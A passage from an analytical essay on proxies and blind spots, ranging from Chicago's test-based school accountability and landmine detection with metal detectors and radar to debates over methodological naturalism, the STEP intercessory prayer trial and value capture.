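The argument depends on someone eventually measuring the target. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of cancer approvals from 2006 to 2025. The researchers worry about the FDA's practice of sometimes granting regular approval at the outset based on a surrogate, without the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. This may be the riskier use of a proxy for patients, because the word "regular" suggests stronger evidence.

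### Chicago's tests and the subjects they left out

Chicago's school officials used test scores as a proxy, which changed how teachers spent their time. In 1996 the city's school district became the first large one in America to attach serious consequences to test scores. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades (aged roughly 8 to 14) had to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who fell short went to summer school and retook the test, and those who failed again usually repeated the year. About 20% of third-graders repeated the year after the first round.

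The district also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs if scores did not improve. Science and social studies scores did not count. In the first year, 71 elementary schools with more than 45,000 pupils in total were on probation.

In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) used individual pupils' records to compare scores after the policy began with the earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities. Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply, outpacing both. The gains were roughly two to four times as large as those in science and social studies.

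This fits the multitask model, in which employees shift effort towards whatever their employer rewards. But science and social studies scores also rose. If teachers had a fixed amount of effort to divide, better results in the tested subjects should have meant worse results in the others. Perhaps Chicago's schools had unused capacity and could improve every subject at once. Pupils who read better may also do better on a science test without learning more science.

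Jacob's figures for the untested subjects come from only two grades over a few years, so they aren't conclusive. But they suggest that schools changed their priorities, especially for weaker pupils. Low-achieving pupils gained significantly less than their classmates in science and social studies, although they gained slightly more in reading and mathematics.

Jacob cites a survey in Kentucky that provides direct evidence about teaching time. The state tested different subjects in different grades, and elementary teachers reported moving time between mathematics and science to match. This shift did not necessarily reduce the total time for science, since a school could teach more of it in the grades that took the science test.

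### What the test left out of mathematics

A test can also miss much of the subject it is meant to cover. Jacob compared pupils' answers to identical mathematics questions in 1998 and in earlier years. The share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points on harder skills such as estimating, interpreting data and solving word problems. Pupils improved little or not at all on questions that required several steps. Basic skills are easier to drill, and they make up a large part of the Iowa test.

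Jacob suggests that reading scores, by contrast, rose because pupils concentrated for longer during the test, since the results now mattered to them. The gains were similar for every type of question, but pupils improved by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and by only 3.6 points on the first fifth. Extra guessing could explain at most 10% to 15% of the gains. Cheating by staff increased substantially but explained only a very small part of the gains.

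Chicago's pupils also sat a state exam that didn't affect whether they moved up a grade, so it serves as a rough check on whether they had learned more in general. Their scores on it showed no comparable jump after 1996. After allowing for earlier trends, Jacob estimates that the policy, if anything, slightly lowered these scores.

The state exam is an imperfect check. Before 1996 it mattered most to schools, because newspapers published the results and the state used them to identify weak schools. Teachers may have stopped preparing pupils for it when they began preparing them for the Iowa test, which would hide some real learning. The state exam also put more weight on problem-solving than the Iowa test did. Scores on the state exam kept rising in absolute terms, so Jacob allows that pupils may not have lost much in other skills.

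Schools could also raise their average without any child learning more, by changing which pupils it included. After the policy began, they placed more children in special education, where many pupils' scores didn't count. They also held more children back in grades the promotion rule didn't cover, which gave those children another year to prepare.

Results elsewhere were mixed. Jacob cites modest gains after a similar policy in South Carolina and substantial gains in Texas, but few benefits in Dallas and no improvement relative to the rest of the state in Charlotte, North Carolina. Issues in Science and Technology's *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* recommends that officials use test-based incentives carefully and evaluate the results. Chicago's record supports that advice. The policy probably improved arithmetic and concentration there, but whether it was worthwhile depends on how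 much people value those abilities compared with the skills and subjects that gained less.

### How much scrap for each mine

Deminers use metal as a proxy for explosives, and most of the metal they find is scrap. RAND's *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003) reports that detectors in Cambodia signalled 200 million items between 1992 and 1998, of which 90,000, or about one in 2,200, were anti-personnel mines or other explosives.

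Later figures come from HSTAMIDS, which combines a metal detector with ground-penetrating radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *HSTAMIDS Long Term Operational Evaluations* (2009) gives separate results for two charities in Cambodia, the HALO Trust and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG). *The Detection Problem* (Evans, Temple and Nelson, 2024) gives totals for Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo over a longer period. These totals probably include many of the same finds.

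| | Metal signals | Mines found | Metal signals per mine | Signals left after radar, per mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO, 2006–2008 | 2,157,108 | 8,317 | 259 | 12 |
| MAG, 2007–2008 | 113,616 | 793 | 143 | 27 |
| Three countries, 2006–2021 | 33,437,336 | 56,907 | 588 | 32 |

The number of metal signals per mine depends mainly on how much scrap and how many mines are in the ground, so the rows can't be used to rank the charities or their equipment. They do show how much work results from using metal as a proxy for mines. Without a way to tell scrap from mines, deminers have to dig carefully at hundreds of places for each mine. Where scrap is densest, detectors become useless and deminers excavate all the topsoil to a fixed depth.

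Scrap leads to wasted digging and can also contribute to missed mines, because a tired operator is more likely to overlook a real signal. RAND attributes more than a quarter of deminers' accidents to missed mines.

### When the enemy knows the proxy

Scrap metal confuses deminers by accident, but mine-makers can choose how much metal to use. In 1942 almost all mines contained substantial metal, and armies began to use electronic detectors widely. As the war went on, makers produced mines with much less metal. Shortages and cost may have encouraged the change, but whatever the motive, it made metal a less reliable sign of explosives.

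Dogs responded to different features of a mine than metal detectors did. In British trials in 1943, they found nine of ten mines on one kilometre of road, whereas a soldier with a metal detector found four. But dogs had weaknesses too. The army formed dog platoons, which did badly the next summer on an airfield where there had been heavy fighting, and their commander lost a foot.

By April 1944 the US Army had a detector that used radio waves to register differences between a buried object and the surrounding soil, whatever the object was made of. It produced more than 25,000 of them that year. But the detector also responded to stones, roots and puddles, and it was poor at finding one common type of mine that contained plenty of metal. The army soon withdrew it.

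By February 1946 British officials had concluded that a mine's casing could vary and that the explosive and its detonator were the only parts every mine had to contain. Metal was a proxy that correlated with mines, and mine-makers could change that correlation.

Even a few undetectable mines limit what a perfect operator can achieve. If a share u of the mines gives no signal and the detector has sensitivity s to the rest, the operator finds a share

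(1 − u) × s

of them all. Demining programmes have commonly aimed to find 99.6% of mines. If more than four mines in a thousand give no signal, no improvement in s will reach that standard.

### Adding radar

HSTAMIDS revives the wartime idea with modern computing. Its radar sends radio waves into the ground and picks up reflections from objects that differ from the soil. A nail gives a strong metal signal but hardly any reflection, whereas a mine usually gives both. The operator marks a spot as a probable mine if both sensors respond, and as scrap if only the metal detector does.

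*The HALO Trust and HSTAMIDS* (Boshoff and Cresci, 2008) describes a trial that began in Cambodian minefields in 2006. Six local deminers searched with the new detector and classified each metal signal. Others then cleared the same ground in the usual way without knowing the classifications, so the organizers could compare each one with what was in the ground.

Within a week some operators were rejecting nearly all the scrap. This worried the organizers because the mines in that field contained a lot of metal, and the operators might have been listening for a loud tone instead of using the radar. So the organizers hid harmless copies of a low-metal mine in the search lanes. The operators became slightly more cautious but still classified about 93% of signals as scrap, and the organizers eventually stopped re-clearing all the ground.

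By June 2008 the teams had investigated about 1.4 million signals, found 5,610 mines and reported a "clutter rejection" rate of 95.2%. This rate is also an incomplete proxy. The Defense Department's later figures show that it is the share of all signals that operators called scrap, so an operator who called everything scrap would score 100% and miss every mine. The re-clearing and the hidden copies are much better evidence that the detector worked. The published results would be more informative if they included the share of hidden copies that operators found.

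One operator did mistake a real mine for scrap, in ground so full of metal that the constant alarms had tired the operator's hearing. Other deminers found the mine because they were still digging up signals classified as scrap, using a quicker method with long-handled tools. The organizers then limited how much scrap an operator should work in and rotated operators daily. Boshoff worked for HALO and Cresci for the American programme that ran the trial with it, so both had an interest in the trial's success, but they report this failure.

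The radar also found a few mines on its own. In one field that often flooded, an operator noticed a clear reflection with no metal signal and marked the spot. The spot held a low-metal mine so decayed that none of the metal detectors the team tried could detect it. The team later found several more by radar alone.

Whether radar helps with such mines depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose the metal detector has sensitivity s₁ to some kind of mine, the radar has sensitivity s₂, and their misses are independent. The two possible rules give:

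| Rule for digging | Combined sensitivity | Ordinary mine (s₁ = 0.95, s₂ = 0.80) | Mine without metal (s₁ = 0, s₂ = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors respond | s₁ × s₂ | 0.76 | 0 |
| Either sensor responds | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) | 0.99 | 0.80 |

These sensitivities are invented. Requiring both signals rules out most of the scrap but also misses some ordinary mines and every mine without metal. Accepting either signal finds more mines, but deminers then have to dig up the scrap as well as the rocks and roots that reflect radar. The 95% reduction comes from requiring both signals, and operators found the decayed mine because they also had instructions to mark clear radar signals.

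RAND recommends combining sensors that detect different features of a mine and are set off by different harmless objects. In the full study, *Alternatives for Landmine Detection* (2003), Gibson and Lockwood proposed developing such a system over five to eight years. They estimated that clearing the world's mines at the existing pace would take 450 to 500 years. Progress has been slower than they hoped. Evans and colleagues report that most humanitarian deminers still use ordinary metal detectors, partly because combined detectors are expensive. They also report that radar performs poorly in saturated ground.

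### Making the mine fit the detector

Governments have also tried to restore the link between metal signals and mines by changing the mines. The 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits anti-personnel mines that deminers can't detect. According to the text in GICHD's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, each mine must give commonly available equipment a signal equivalent to that from at least 8 grams of iron in a single piece.

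The United Nations' summary, UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, describes this as a requirement for enough metal, but the protocol itself specifies the signal and leaves the material open. For mines made before 1997, an army may instead attach something that gives the signal and isn't easy to remove, provided it does so before laying them. Governments that could not comply at once could defer the rule for these older mines by up to nine years, but they had to minimize their use in the meantime and could not transfer them.

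The protocol changes how mines are made, so a detector should find more of them, whereas Eddington's ichthyologist kept his rule true by redefining fish. The US Army once acted more like the ichthyologist. Evans and colleagues report that when the army was choosing a new detector around 1991, none of the candidates could find low-metal test targets. The testers added steel to the targets, which improved the test results but made no enemy mine easier to find, and the army bought one of the detectors.

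Changing the target works best when whoever controls it also wants people to find it. Gas companies add a strong smell to odorless natural gas because they want customers to notice leaks. An army may want to spare civilians and clear its own mines after a war, but mines that are easy to detect are also easier for enemy soldiers to clear. An agreement can help if each side accepts that disadvantage in return for the other side doing the same. Compliance is also fairly easy to test, since an inspector can hold a detector over a mine from the stockpile.

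The first protocol of the same convention similarly bans weapons that injure mainly by fragments that X-rays can't detect in the body. An army can accept this ban with little military disadvantage, because a surgeon's difficulty in finding a fragment hardly affects the battle.

The 8-gram rule does nothing about low-metal mines already in the ground, and it can't bind armed groups that ignore it. Evans and colleagues count 106 states that have accepted the protocol. The rule covers only anti-personnel mines, and the detectability of other mines was among the most contentious topics in United Nations talks in 2006. The rule makes missed mines less likely, but it doesn't reduce the digging, because a mine that gives the signal of 8 grams of iron still resembles scrap that gives the same signal.

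### Optimization, opponents and neither

The heart drugs would have harmed patients even if nobody had been trying to improve a number. Flecainide would have been just as dangerous to one of these patients if a doctor had prescribed it for some other reason. The proxy contributed to the harm because doctors took the reduction in extra beats as a sign that the drugs were helping. If companies had searched for stronger suppressors of extra beats, they might have made the harm worse.

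The changes in Chicago's classrooms did depend on people trying to raise test scores. The district had given the Iowa test for years before 1996, but little was at stake, so teachers had little reason to put preparing for it ahead of teaching science. Lowering the stakes might therefore remove much of the distortion, whereas a patient already taking flecainide would not be helped if the doctor stopped caring about extra heartbeats.

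Mine-makers who reduce the metal in their mines to defeat detectors want the deminer to fail, whereas teachers who drill arithmetic usually want their pupils to learn. Scrap metal causes problems even without an opponent or any optimization. Shell fragments would make the mines' signals hard to pick out even if every mine were solid iron.

Counting deaths gave the heart trial its answer, and it will work for the next drug too, because a damaged heart does not change in response to how doctors measure it. Deminers who add radar can't assume the same of mines, because mine makers can study the radar and design new mines to evade it.

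## Whether a blind spot is principled or accidental

When a metal detector misses a mine, deminers need to know whether a better metal detector would have found it. If so, the blind spot is accidental. It comes from settings, habit, cost or history, and people can remove it without changing their method. If not, the blind spot is principled, meaning that it follows from how the instrument or method works, and more effort with the same method cannot remove it. Deminers who confuse the two might spend years improving an instrument that could never do the job, or give up on one that only needed a better receiver.

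### Three tests

Three questions help to tell these blind spots apart. Suppose a metal detector has missed a plastic bottle and a tiny metal pin:

| | Plastic bottle | Tiny metal pin |
|---|---|---|
| Does the miss follow from the instrument's working principle? | Yes. The detector senses currents that it induces, and plastic carries practically none. | No. Currents flow in the pin but are too weak to set off the alarm. |
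| Would a more sensitive version of the same instrument remove the miss? | No | Yes |
| Could a different instrument find the object? | Yes, a spade | Yes, a spade |

The last question has the same answer for both objects, so it doesn't distinguish principled blind spots from accidental ones. Its answer does show how far a blind spot extends, since people can find plastic even though metal detectors can't.

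Whether a blind spot is principled also depends on how we describe the instrument. If a metal detector is a device that senses induced currents, it can't find plastic. But if we describe it more broadly, as a device that sends electromagnetic fields into the ground and picks up what comes back, then ground-penetrating radar, which can find plastic, is a version of the same instrument. A blind spot is therefore principled only relative to a stated working principle. Engineers can state that principle for a metal detector, but people disagree about what the working principle of science is.

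### Comte's stars and Pauli's particle

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could work out the shapes, distances, sizes and motions of the stars but would never find a way to study their chemical composition. Chemists of his day analysed substances by handling them, but people could only look at stars.

Looking at starlight turned out to be enough to learn what stars contain. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen heated substances in a flame, passed the light through a prism, and found that each element produced its own pattern of bright lines. Kirchhoff matched some of these patterns to dark lines in sunlight and concluded that the Sun's atmosphere contains sodium. Astronomers soon analysed other stars in the same way. In 1868 they noticed a line in the Sun's light that matched no known element. They attributed it to a new element, which they named helium,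 and chemists found helium on Earth in 1895.

Comte was right that the telescopes he knew couldn't show what a star is made of, because a bigger telescope only gives a brighter and sharper image. But he wrongly concluded that no other instrument ever could.

The physicist Wolfgang Pauli was too pessimistic about detecting a signal that was merely weak. When certain atomic nuclei decay, the electrons they emit usually carry less energy than the nuclei have lost. In 1930 Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the rest. According to a well-known story, he then said he had done a terrible thing by proposing a particle that nobody could detect. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls gave his pessimism some support in 1934 by calculating that a neutrino could typically pass through about a thousand light years of solid matter.

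If N particles pass through a detector and each has a probability p of leaving a trace, the expected number of traces is

N × p

When a metal detector is used to look for plastic, the probability of detection, p, is effectively zero, so increasing the number of trials, N, doesn't help. For neutrinos, p is minute but above zero, so a large enough N makes detection possible. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced that they had detected neutrinos beside a nuclear reactor in South Carolina. Roughly ten trillion neutrinos passed through each square centimetre there every second, and they recorded about three an hour.

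These stories are well known because the pessimists were wrong, so they can't show how often such claims fail. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer consider proposals for perpetual motion machines, and nobody has built one since. In *How not to attack Intelligent Design Creationism*, Boudry, Blancke and Braeckman call the decision reasonable even at the time. Physicists had not yet worked out the laws of thermodynamics, but every earlier proposal had failed and reviewing new ones took a lot of work.

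### Can scientists study the supernatural?

Methodological naturalism is the rule that scientific explanations may appeal only to natural phenomena. It differs from metaphysical naturalism, the belief that nothing exists beyond nature. A biologist who believes in God can follow the rule by explaining a fossil without appealing to God. Philosophers disagree about whether the supernatural is a principled blind spot of science or something scientists ignore for practical reasons.

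Donahue (2024), in *Methodological Naturalism, Analyzed*, illustrates the two views with two ideas that scientists ignore. One is that you are a brain in a vat and a mad scientist feeds you every experience you have. Scientists arguably cannot test this, since any reading they took could be part of the deception. The other is that somebody has built a perpetual motion machine. Scientists could test that, but so many such claims have failed that they no longer bother.

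On the intrinsic view, the supernatural is like the brain in the vat, and the rule against invoking it is part of what makes an inquiry scientific. The philosophers Robert Pennock, Michael Ruse and Hans Halvorson have defended versions of this view, though Ruse later moved towards a more practical justification. On the provisional view, which Boudry and his co-authors defend, the supernatural is like the perpetual motion machine. Scientists ignore the supernatural because explanations that invoke it have failed, and strong enough evidence could change their minds.

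In 2005 an American court considered whether a school district could present intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent being designed living things, in biology lessons. Judge John E. Jones ruled that it was not science, partly because science is limited to natural explanations "by definition and by convention." Boudry and colleagues also reject intelligent design, but they want scientists to reject it for lack of evidence. They argue that ruling it out in advance lets its supporters complain that scientists have treated it unfairly.

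Both views require some idea of what "natural" means. The neutrino had neither mass nor size in Enrico Fermi's theory of 1934, so an eighteenth-century scientist might well have refused to call it natural. Halvorson (2014), in *Why methodological naturalism?*, suspects that people stretch the word to cover whatever appears in a successful theory. If so, successful theories mention only natural things by definition. Donahue replies that clear cases are enough. Nobody confuses galaxies and polar bears with gods and ghosts, and people can use the word "knowledge" even though they can't define it precisely either.

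### Is the rule part of science?

Ruse wrote in 1982 that science "by definition deals only with the natural." Donahue replies, borrowing a joke from the philosopher Elliott Sober, that if someone had good empirical evidence of a god, it would hardly matter whether we called the research "science" or "shmience." A definition can't show that such evidence is impossible, just as Eddington's ichthyologist couldn't remove small fish from the sea by redefining the word "fish."

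Pennock and Barbara Forrest also use a definition under which anything scientists manage to study is natural. Boudry and colleagues imagine that supporters of intelligent design have proved that a designer exists outside the known universe. Their opponents could still call the designer natural and say the rule stands, but the supporters would hardly mind.

Pennock also argues from laws of nature. Scientists look for regularities, and he thinks they could not run controlled experiments without assuming that no supernatural being interferes. The biologist Richard Lewontin made the point more strongly, saying that if one miracle can occur, "there is no limit."

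Boudry and colleagues reply that a supernatural power might be limited and even predictable. For example, prayer might heal people, but only if the Catholic Church had approved the prayer and a Catholic priest had baptised the patient. Physicists would then have to revise some basic beliefs, but most experiments would carry on as before. If a devil spoiled every experiment, science would be useless, but that would not show that the devil did not exist. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane assumed that no god or devil meddled with his experiments, and justified this by the success he had achieved with that assumption.

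Donahue adds that scientists do not always explain things by citing laws. To explain how the continents reached their present positions, geologists look for past events that would best account for the evidence. It isn't obvious why a supernatural event could never be the best explanation.

Halvorson argues that scientists look for truths they can bring under general patterns, chiefly laws and mathematical models, and don't try to collect every other truth, such as what he ate for breakfast. He compares them to farmers, who give up some foods that only foragers find in return for a reliable supply. A geometrical description of his wife's hands would give the exact size of her fingers but omit their colour and softness. He thinks God, as a free agent whom no law binds, would not fit into an equation either, so people who believe in God should expect physicists to leave God out.

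This argument is a good reason not to treat God's absence from physics as evidence against God, just as the absence of wild berries from a farmer's harvest is not evidence that there are none. But it fits mathematical physics better than the study of the past, where scientists also try to explain single events. Halvorson accepts that the argument does not apply to sciences with different aims.

Donahue thinks the most promising argument is from empirical method. If the stars rearranged themselves into a message, astronomers could photograph it, but it would be evidence for God only if it were more probable with a God than without one. Nobody can establish that by observing how gods behave, so this step of the argument belongs to philosophy. Donahue also borrows the philosopher Robin Collins's requirement that a scientific explanation should invoke causes that other branches of science can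 examine. Particle physicists can study the fireball of the Big Bang in detail, and biologists can trace the nerves and muscles involved when a child knocks a glass off a table, but no science could describe how God parted the Red Sea.

Donahue concedes that this excludes only some supernatural claims. Sober points out that "God loves me" predicts nothing in particular, but a claim about how the supernatural affects the physical world may well make predictions. The claim that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago, for example, conflicts with evidence that it is 4.5 billion years old. Boudry and colleagues add that people can make natural claims untestable too, for instance by saying that the elves in their garden vanish whenever anyone looks.

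The argument from empirical method therefore supports a narrower limit on science than the intrinsic view requires. Scientists might detect a supernatural effect without being able to establish its cause scientifically, much as a metal detector can sound over a mine without distinguishing it from scrap.

### How good is the track record?

Boudry and colleagues point out that supernatural explanations can't have failed unless they could have succeeded. Anyone who cites their failures must therefore accept that scientists could test them. They note that Forrest claims both that the supernatural has a poor record and that evidence for it is impossible.

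Donahue reviews four of the failures. Newton credited God with making the planets orbit the Sun in the same direction and plane, and Laplace later explained this by how the solar system formed. Biologists gave up the idea that a non-physical force keeps organisms alive. Geologists tried and failed to fit the rocks to the flood in Genesis. Darwin explained how species develop without a designer.

Even if someone had picked these four questions at random, finding natural answers to all four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with supernatural answers to about half of all such questions. The full record is much longer and includes lightning, eclipses and epidemics, but it isn't a random sample either. Some philosophers argue that the origin of the universe and the nature of the mind are too unlike planetary orbits for past successes to be much of a guide. Donahue partly agrees, and thinks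 the case for the rule is weaker on those two questions than in the study of fossils.

The comparison with perpetual motion also makes the provisional view look stronger than it is. Physicists now reject perpetual motion machines because of conservation of energy, which they have tested in a huge range of systems. No similarly tested law rules out gods. The record is still a good reason for scientists to look for natural explanations first.

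### A restricted rule

If God had created the first living cell by a miracle, biologists who accepted only natural explanations could never discover that he had. Philosophers call this the truth-seeking objection. It threatens the intrinsic view if science is also our only means of learning about nature.

Donahue drops that second claim and defends what he calls restricted methodological naturalism, an idea he takes from Erkki Kojonen. On this view, science by its character can offer only natural explanations, but only experience can show which parts of nature have them. If natural explanations failed for the origin of life, the question would pass to philosophers, who could consider a miracle as the explanation. Similarly, a metal detector's physics limits it to finding metal, but people have to dig to learn how much of what lies in a field is metal.

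Robert Larmer objects that biologists in this situation would probably settle on the best natural theory available, which would be false, rather than step aside. Donahue replies that scientists don't have to accept a bad theory, because they can say that they don't know.

It is harder to say when scientists should conclude that natural explanations have failed. A century without an answer might mean that no natural explanation exists, or that nobody has yet built the right instrument, as was once true of the neutrino. Searchers who suspect their metal detector is missing something can dig to find out. Philosophers who take over a question from biologists have no equally decisive check. The restricted view therefore specifies who should deal with a principled blind spot but gives little help in recognizing one.

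### A trial of prayer

Researchers have tested one kind of supernatural claim much as they would test a drug. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek et al., 2006) randomly assigned 1,802 heart bypass patients at six American hospitals to three groups. Strangers prayed for the first group but not the second, and patients in both groups were told that strangers might or might not pray for them. Strangers also prayed for the third group, whose patients were told that this would happen.

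Members of three Christian groups received each patient's first name and last initial. They prayed for 14 days, starting the night before surgery, for a quick recovery without complications. The staff who recorded the results did not know which group a patient was in.

| | Prayed for, not told | Not prayed for, not told | Prayed for and told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 604 | 597 | 601 |
| Any complication within 30 days | 315 (52%) | 304 (51%) | 352 (59%) |
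| A major event, such as a serious complication | 109 (18%) | 80 (13%) | 85 (14%) |
| Deaths within 30 days | 16 | 14 | 13 |

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in complications from about 50% to 40% among patients who didn't know whether strangers were praying for them. They found no fall, though the margin of error allows a small benefit, from 51% to about 47%. Patients who knew about the prayers had more complications than those who received prayers but were unsure of it. Prayer itself can't explain that difference, because both groups received it. Major events were more common in only one of these two groups, which looks more like chance than harm from prayer.

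About 96% of patients in the intercessory prayer trial expected friends, relatives or members of their religious institution to pray for them anyway. The trial therefore compared patients who received some prayer with patients who received slightly more. The American College of Cardiology's *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer* (2010) notes that the trial supports no conclusion about prayers by family and friends.

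Boudry and colleagues think the trial shows that scientists can test supernatural claims, since if prayer healed people, careful trials should reveal it. Someone who thinks the supernatural is beyond science would have to call the experiment pointless, and could not cite its result as a reason to doubt that prayer heals. On Forrest's definition, a positive result would have shown only that prayer is a natural cause not yet understood. Donahue's argument implies that doctors could have established the benefit but would have needed philosophy to attribute it to God.

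Some people involved with prayer or medicine also disagreed about whether to run such trials. The Harvard Gazette (2006) reports that some sceptics thought it a waste of time to study something that goes beyond science. Dusek and Dean Marek, a clergyman who also worked on the trial, answered that doctors want to know whether prayer can help as part of treatment. In Relias Media's *Study says*, the hospital chaplain J. Vincent Guss Jr. objects that such research wrongly presents prayer as a medical technique.

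The disagreement shrinks once people say which claim they mean. If extra prayers from strangers cut complications by ten percentage points, the trial would very probably have shown it, so the result is strong evidence against that claim. If God answers prayers only when there is a good reason to, and nobody knows the reasons, the result was about as likely with such a God as without one, so the trial could not detect this kind of prayer-answering. Levitsky, Hill and colleagues (2002), who described the design before the results were known, wrote that the trial was not meant to determine whether God exists or responds to prayer.

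### Anomalies and miracles

Some religious critics of methodological naturalism think the rule leads scientists to give false explanations. Kathryn Applegate, who defends the rule, has called miracles "the blind spot of science." Torrance (2017), in *Should a Christian Adopt Methodological Naturalism?*, argues that scientists who follow the rule can't recognize miracles as blind spots. They have to offer a natural explanation for everything, and so they "mis-explain the blind spots." For example, a Christian historian who believes that Jesus rose from the dead would have to explain the event professionally as if God had played no part.

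In *Magnets, magic, and other anomalies*, Perry and Ritchie (2018) reply that scientists don't work this way. A scientist who observes something inexplicable should record it as an anomaly, form a testable hypothesis, and wait for more data. "I don't know yet" is always an acceptable answer. They compare the scientist to a volleyball referee who has called a serve out and then gets a text message from her son in the crowd saying it was in. Even if she trusts him completely, she shouldn't change the call, because a referee has to judge by what she sees.

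Torrance replies that Perry and Ritchie have misunderstood what a blind spot is. He means something that cannot have a natural explanation, whereas they describe things that don't have one yet. A scientist who follows the rule can say "I don't know yet" but never "no natural explanation is possible." Torrance wants Christian scientists to be free to say the second about a handful of events, including the creation of the universe from nothing and the resurrection of Jesus. For every other anomaly, he agrees that they should keep looking for natural causes. He also insists that a fact remains a fact whichever discipline can verify it. The serve was either in or out, whatever the referee may take into account, and a cell biologist who can't study distant stars with a microscope still knows that they exist.

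Perry and Ritchie ask scientists to treat every anomaly as a possible accidental blind spot, but Torrance makes a few exceptions. Comte's mistake is a reason to be wary of exceptions, though Torrance bases his on Christian belief rather than on the failure of existing instruments. Anyone who does not share that belief has little reason to accept them.

Mallary (2024), in *Scientific Methods and Sacred Matters*, tests both positions on cancers that disappear without treatment, which doctors see in roughly one of every 60,000 to 100,000 cases. Mallary, whose doctoral supervisors included Torrance, imagines a patient with cancer that several specialists agree is terminal. The patient chooses prayer over treatment, and months later the tumour has shrunk for no known reason. Mallary asks what a Christian medical researcher should say about it.

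Mallary finds that both sides would give nearly the same advice. The researcher should not announce a miracle, because no medical test can identify one, and should not say that God could not have been involved. The researcher should keep looking for natural causes. That search has already produced some leads. In several such cases, an infection seems to have set off an immune response against the cancer.

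At the quoted rate, the roughly 20 million new cancer cases worldwide each year would include about 200 to 330 unexplained recoveries. Many people with cancer pray or have relatives who do, so prayer would come before many of these recoveries even if it had no effect. A recovery after prayer is therefore weak evidence for a miracle unless recoveries are more common among people who are prayed for.

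Mallary concludes that the dispute is mostly about words. Torrance takes methodological naturalism to mean assuming that only natural causes exist, while Perry and Ritchie take it to mean leaving supernatural causes out of scientific work. Mallary's conclusion is convincing for the cancer patient, whose case both sides would handle the same way. But Torrance would still tell scientists not to look for a natural explanation of the resurrection. Mallary would let them study any physical traces it left and leave the question of whether God was responsible to theology.

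### Did physicists exclude purposes on principle?

Methodological naturalism, the rule that keeps gods and ghosts out of science, doesn't exclude the purposes Feser argues for. As Donahue notes, Feser uses "natural" broadly, for whatever arises from a thing's own nature. A match's tendency to produce flame is natural in that sense, so a scientist could accept it and still follow the rule. On Feser's account, physicists left purposes out because of an earlier decision to describe only what they could express mathematically.

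That decision was a historical choice, but the blind spot it created can still be principled. The designers of metal detectors also chose to sense induced currents, and plastic is a principled blind spot of the device they built. If Feser is right about what physicists chose, purposes are a principled blind spot of physics in the same way, and we can't infer anything about the world from their absence in physics.

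This depends on whether physicists set purposes aside without testing them. Aristotle's followers held that a stone falls because it seeks its natural place, and physicists abandoned that explanation after Galileo and Newton found better ones. Its failure is some evidence against purposes of that kind, just as failed attempts to build perpetual motion machines are some evidence against those. Feser's account works better for the purposes he has in mind, which make no difference to any prediction.

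### Values that resist measurement

People who judge something by a number also need to know why it leaves out part of what they care about. A step counter doesn't count swimming, so an insurer that bases discounts on steps has not yet measured it. The insurer could add swimming to its discount scheme, because a waterproof watch can time a swim.

Some values may be impossible to measure. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out that large institutions need numbers that mean the same thing to people who share little background. A teacher's written report might mention that a pupil has begun to ask strange and interesting questions, but only someone who knows the class can judge how much that matters. A grade leaves such details out, which is why an admissions office can compare thousands of applicants by their grades. The omission follows from what makes grades useful, and marking to one decimal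 place would not restore the details, though talking to the teacher might.

Nguyen uses the term value capture for what can happen to people who live with such numbers. They start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and come to follow that version instead. Someone might buy a step counter because they want to be healthy and spend time outdoors, and a year later consider any day with a low count a failure, even if it included a long swim in a lake.

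Value capture goes further than surrogation. A manager who mistakes a survey score for customer satisfaction still wants satisfied customers, whereas after value capture the person wants the score itself. This makes it hard to follow Neth's advice to stop optimizing a proxy once things get worse overall, because the person now judges "worse" by the proxy.

Simple goals can also help. Someone with a vague wish to get fit may do nothing about it until a step counter gives them a target for the evening. Nguyen admires games partly because they offer clear goals. Players can drop those goals when the game ends, but a grade or a citation count is harder to put aside when a career depends on it.

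Claims that a value can't be measured deserve the same suspicion as Comte's claim about the stars. Nobody can observe another person's pain directly, but doctors ask patients to rate it from 0 to 10 and use the answers to adjust treatment. People may also call their work unmeasurable because they don't want it checked.

A university department that wants to reward originality could ask several experts to rate each paper. If the experts agree on what originality is and differ only through independent errors, the error in the average of n ratings shrinks in proportion to

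1 / √n

If the experts' ratings of originality differed only through random error, four times as many experts would halve the error in the average, so the department could measure originality with enough of them. But the experts might still disagree after reading the papers carefully and discussing them, because some value new methods and others new questions. Adding experts would then make the average more stable without settling what the department should value. The department could still count papers, but it would need people to read them, judge which were original, and defend those judgments.
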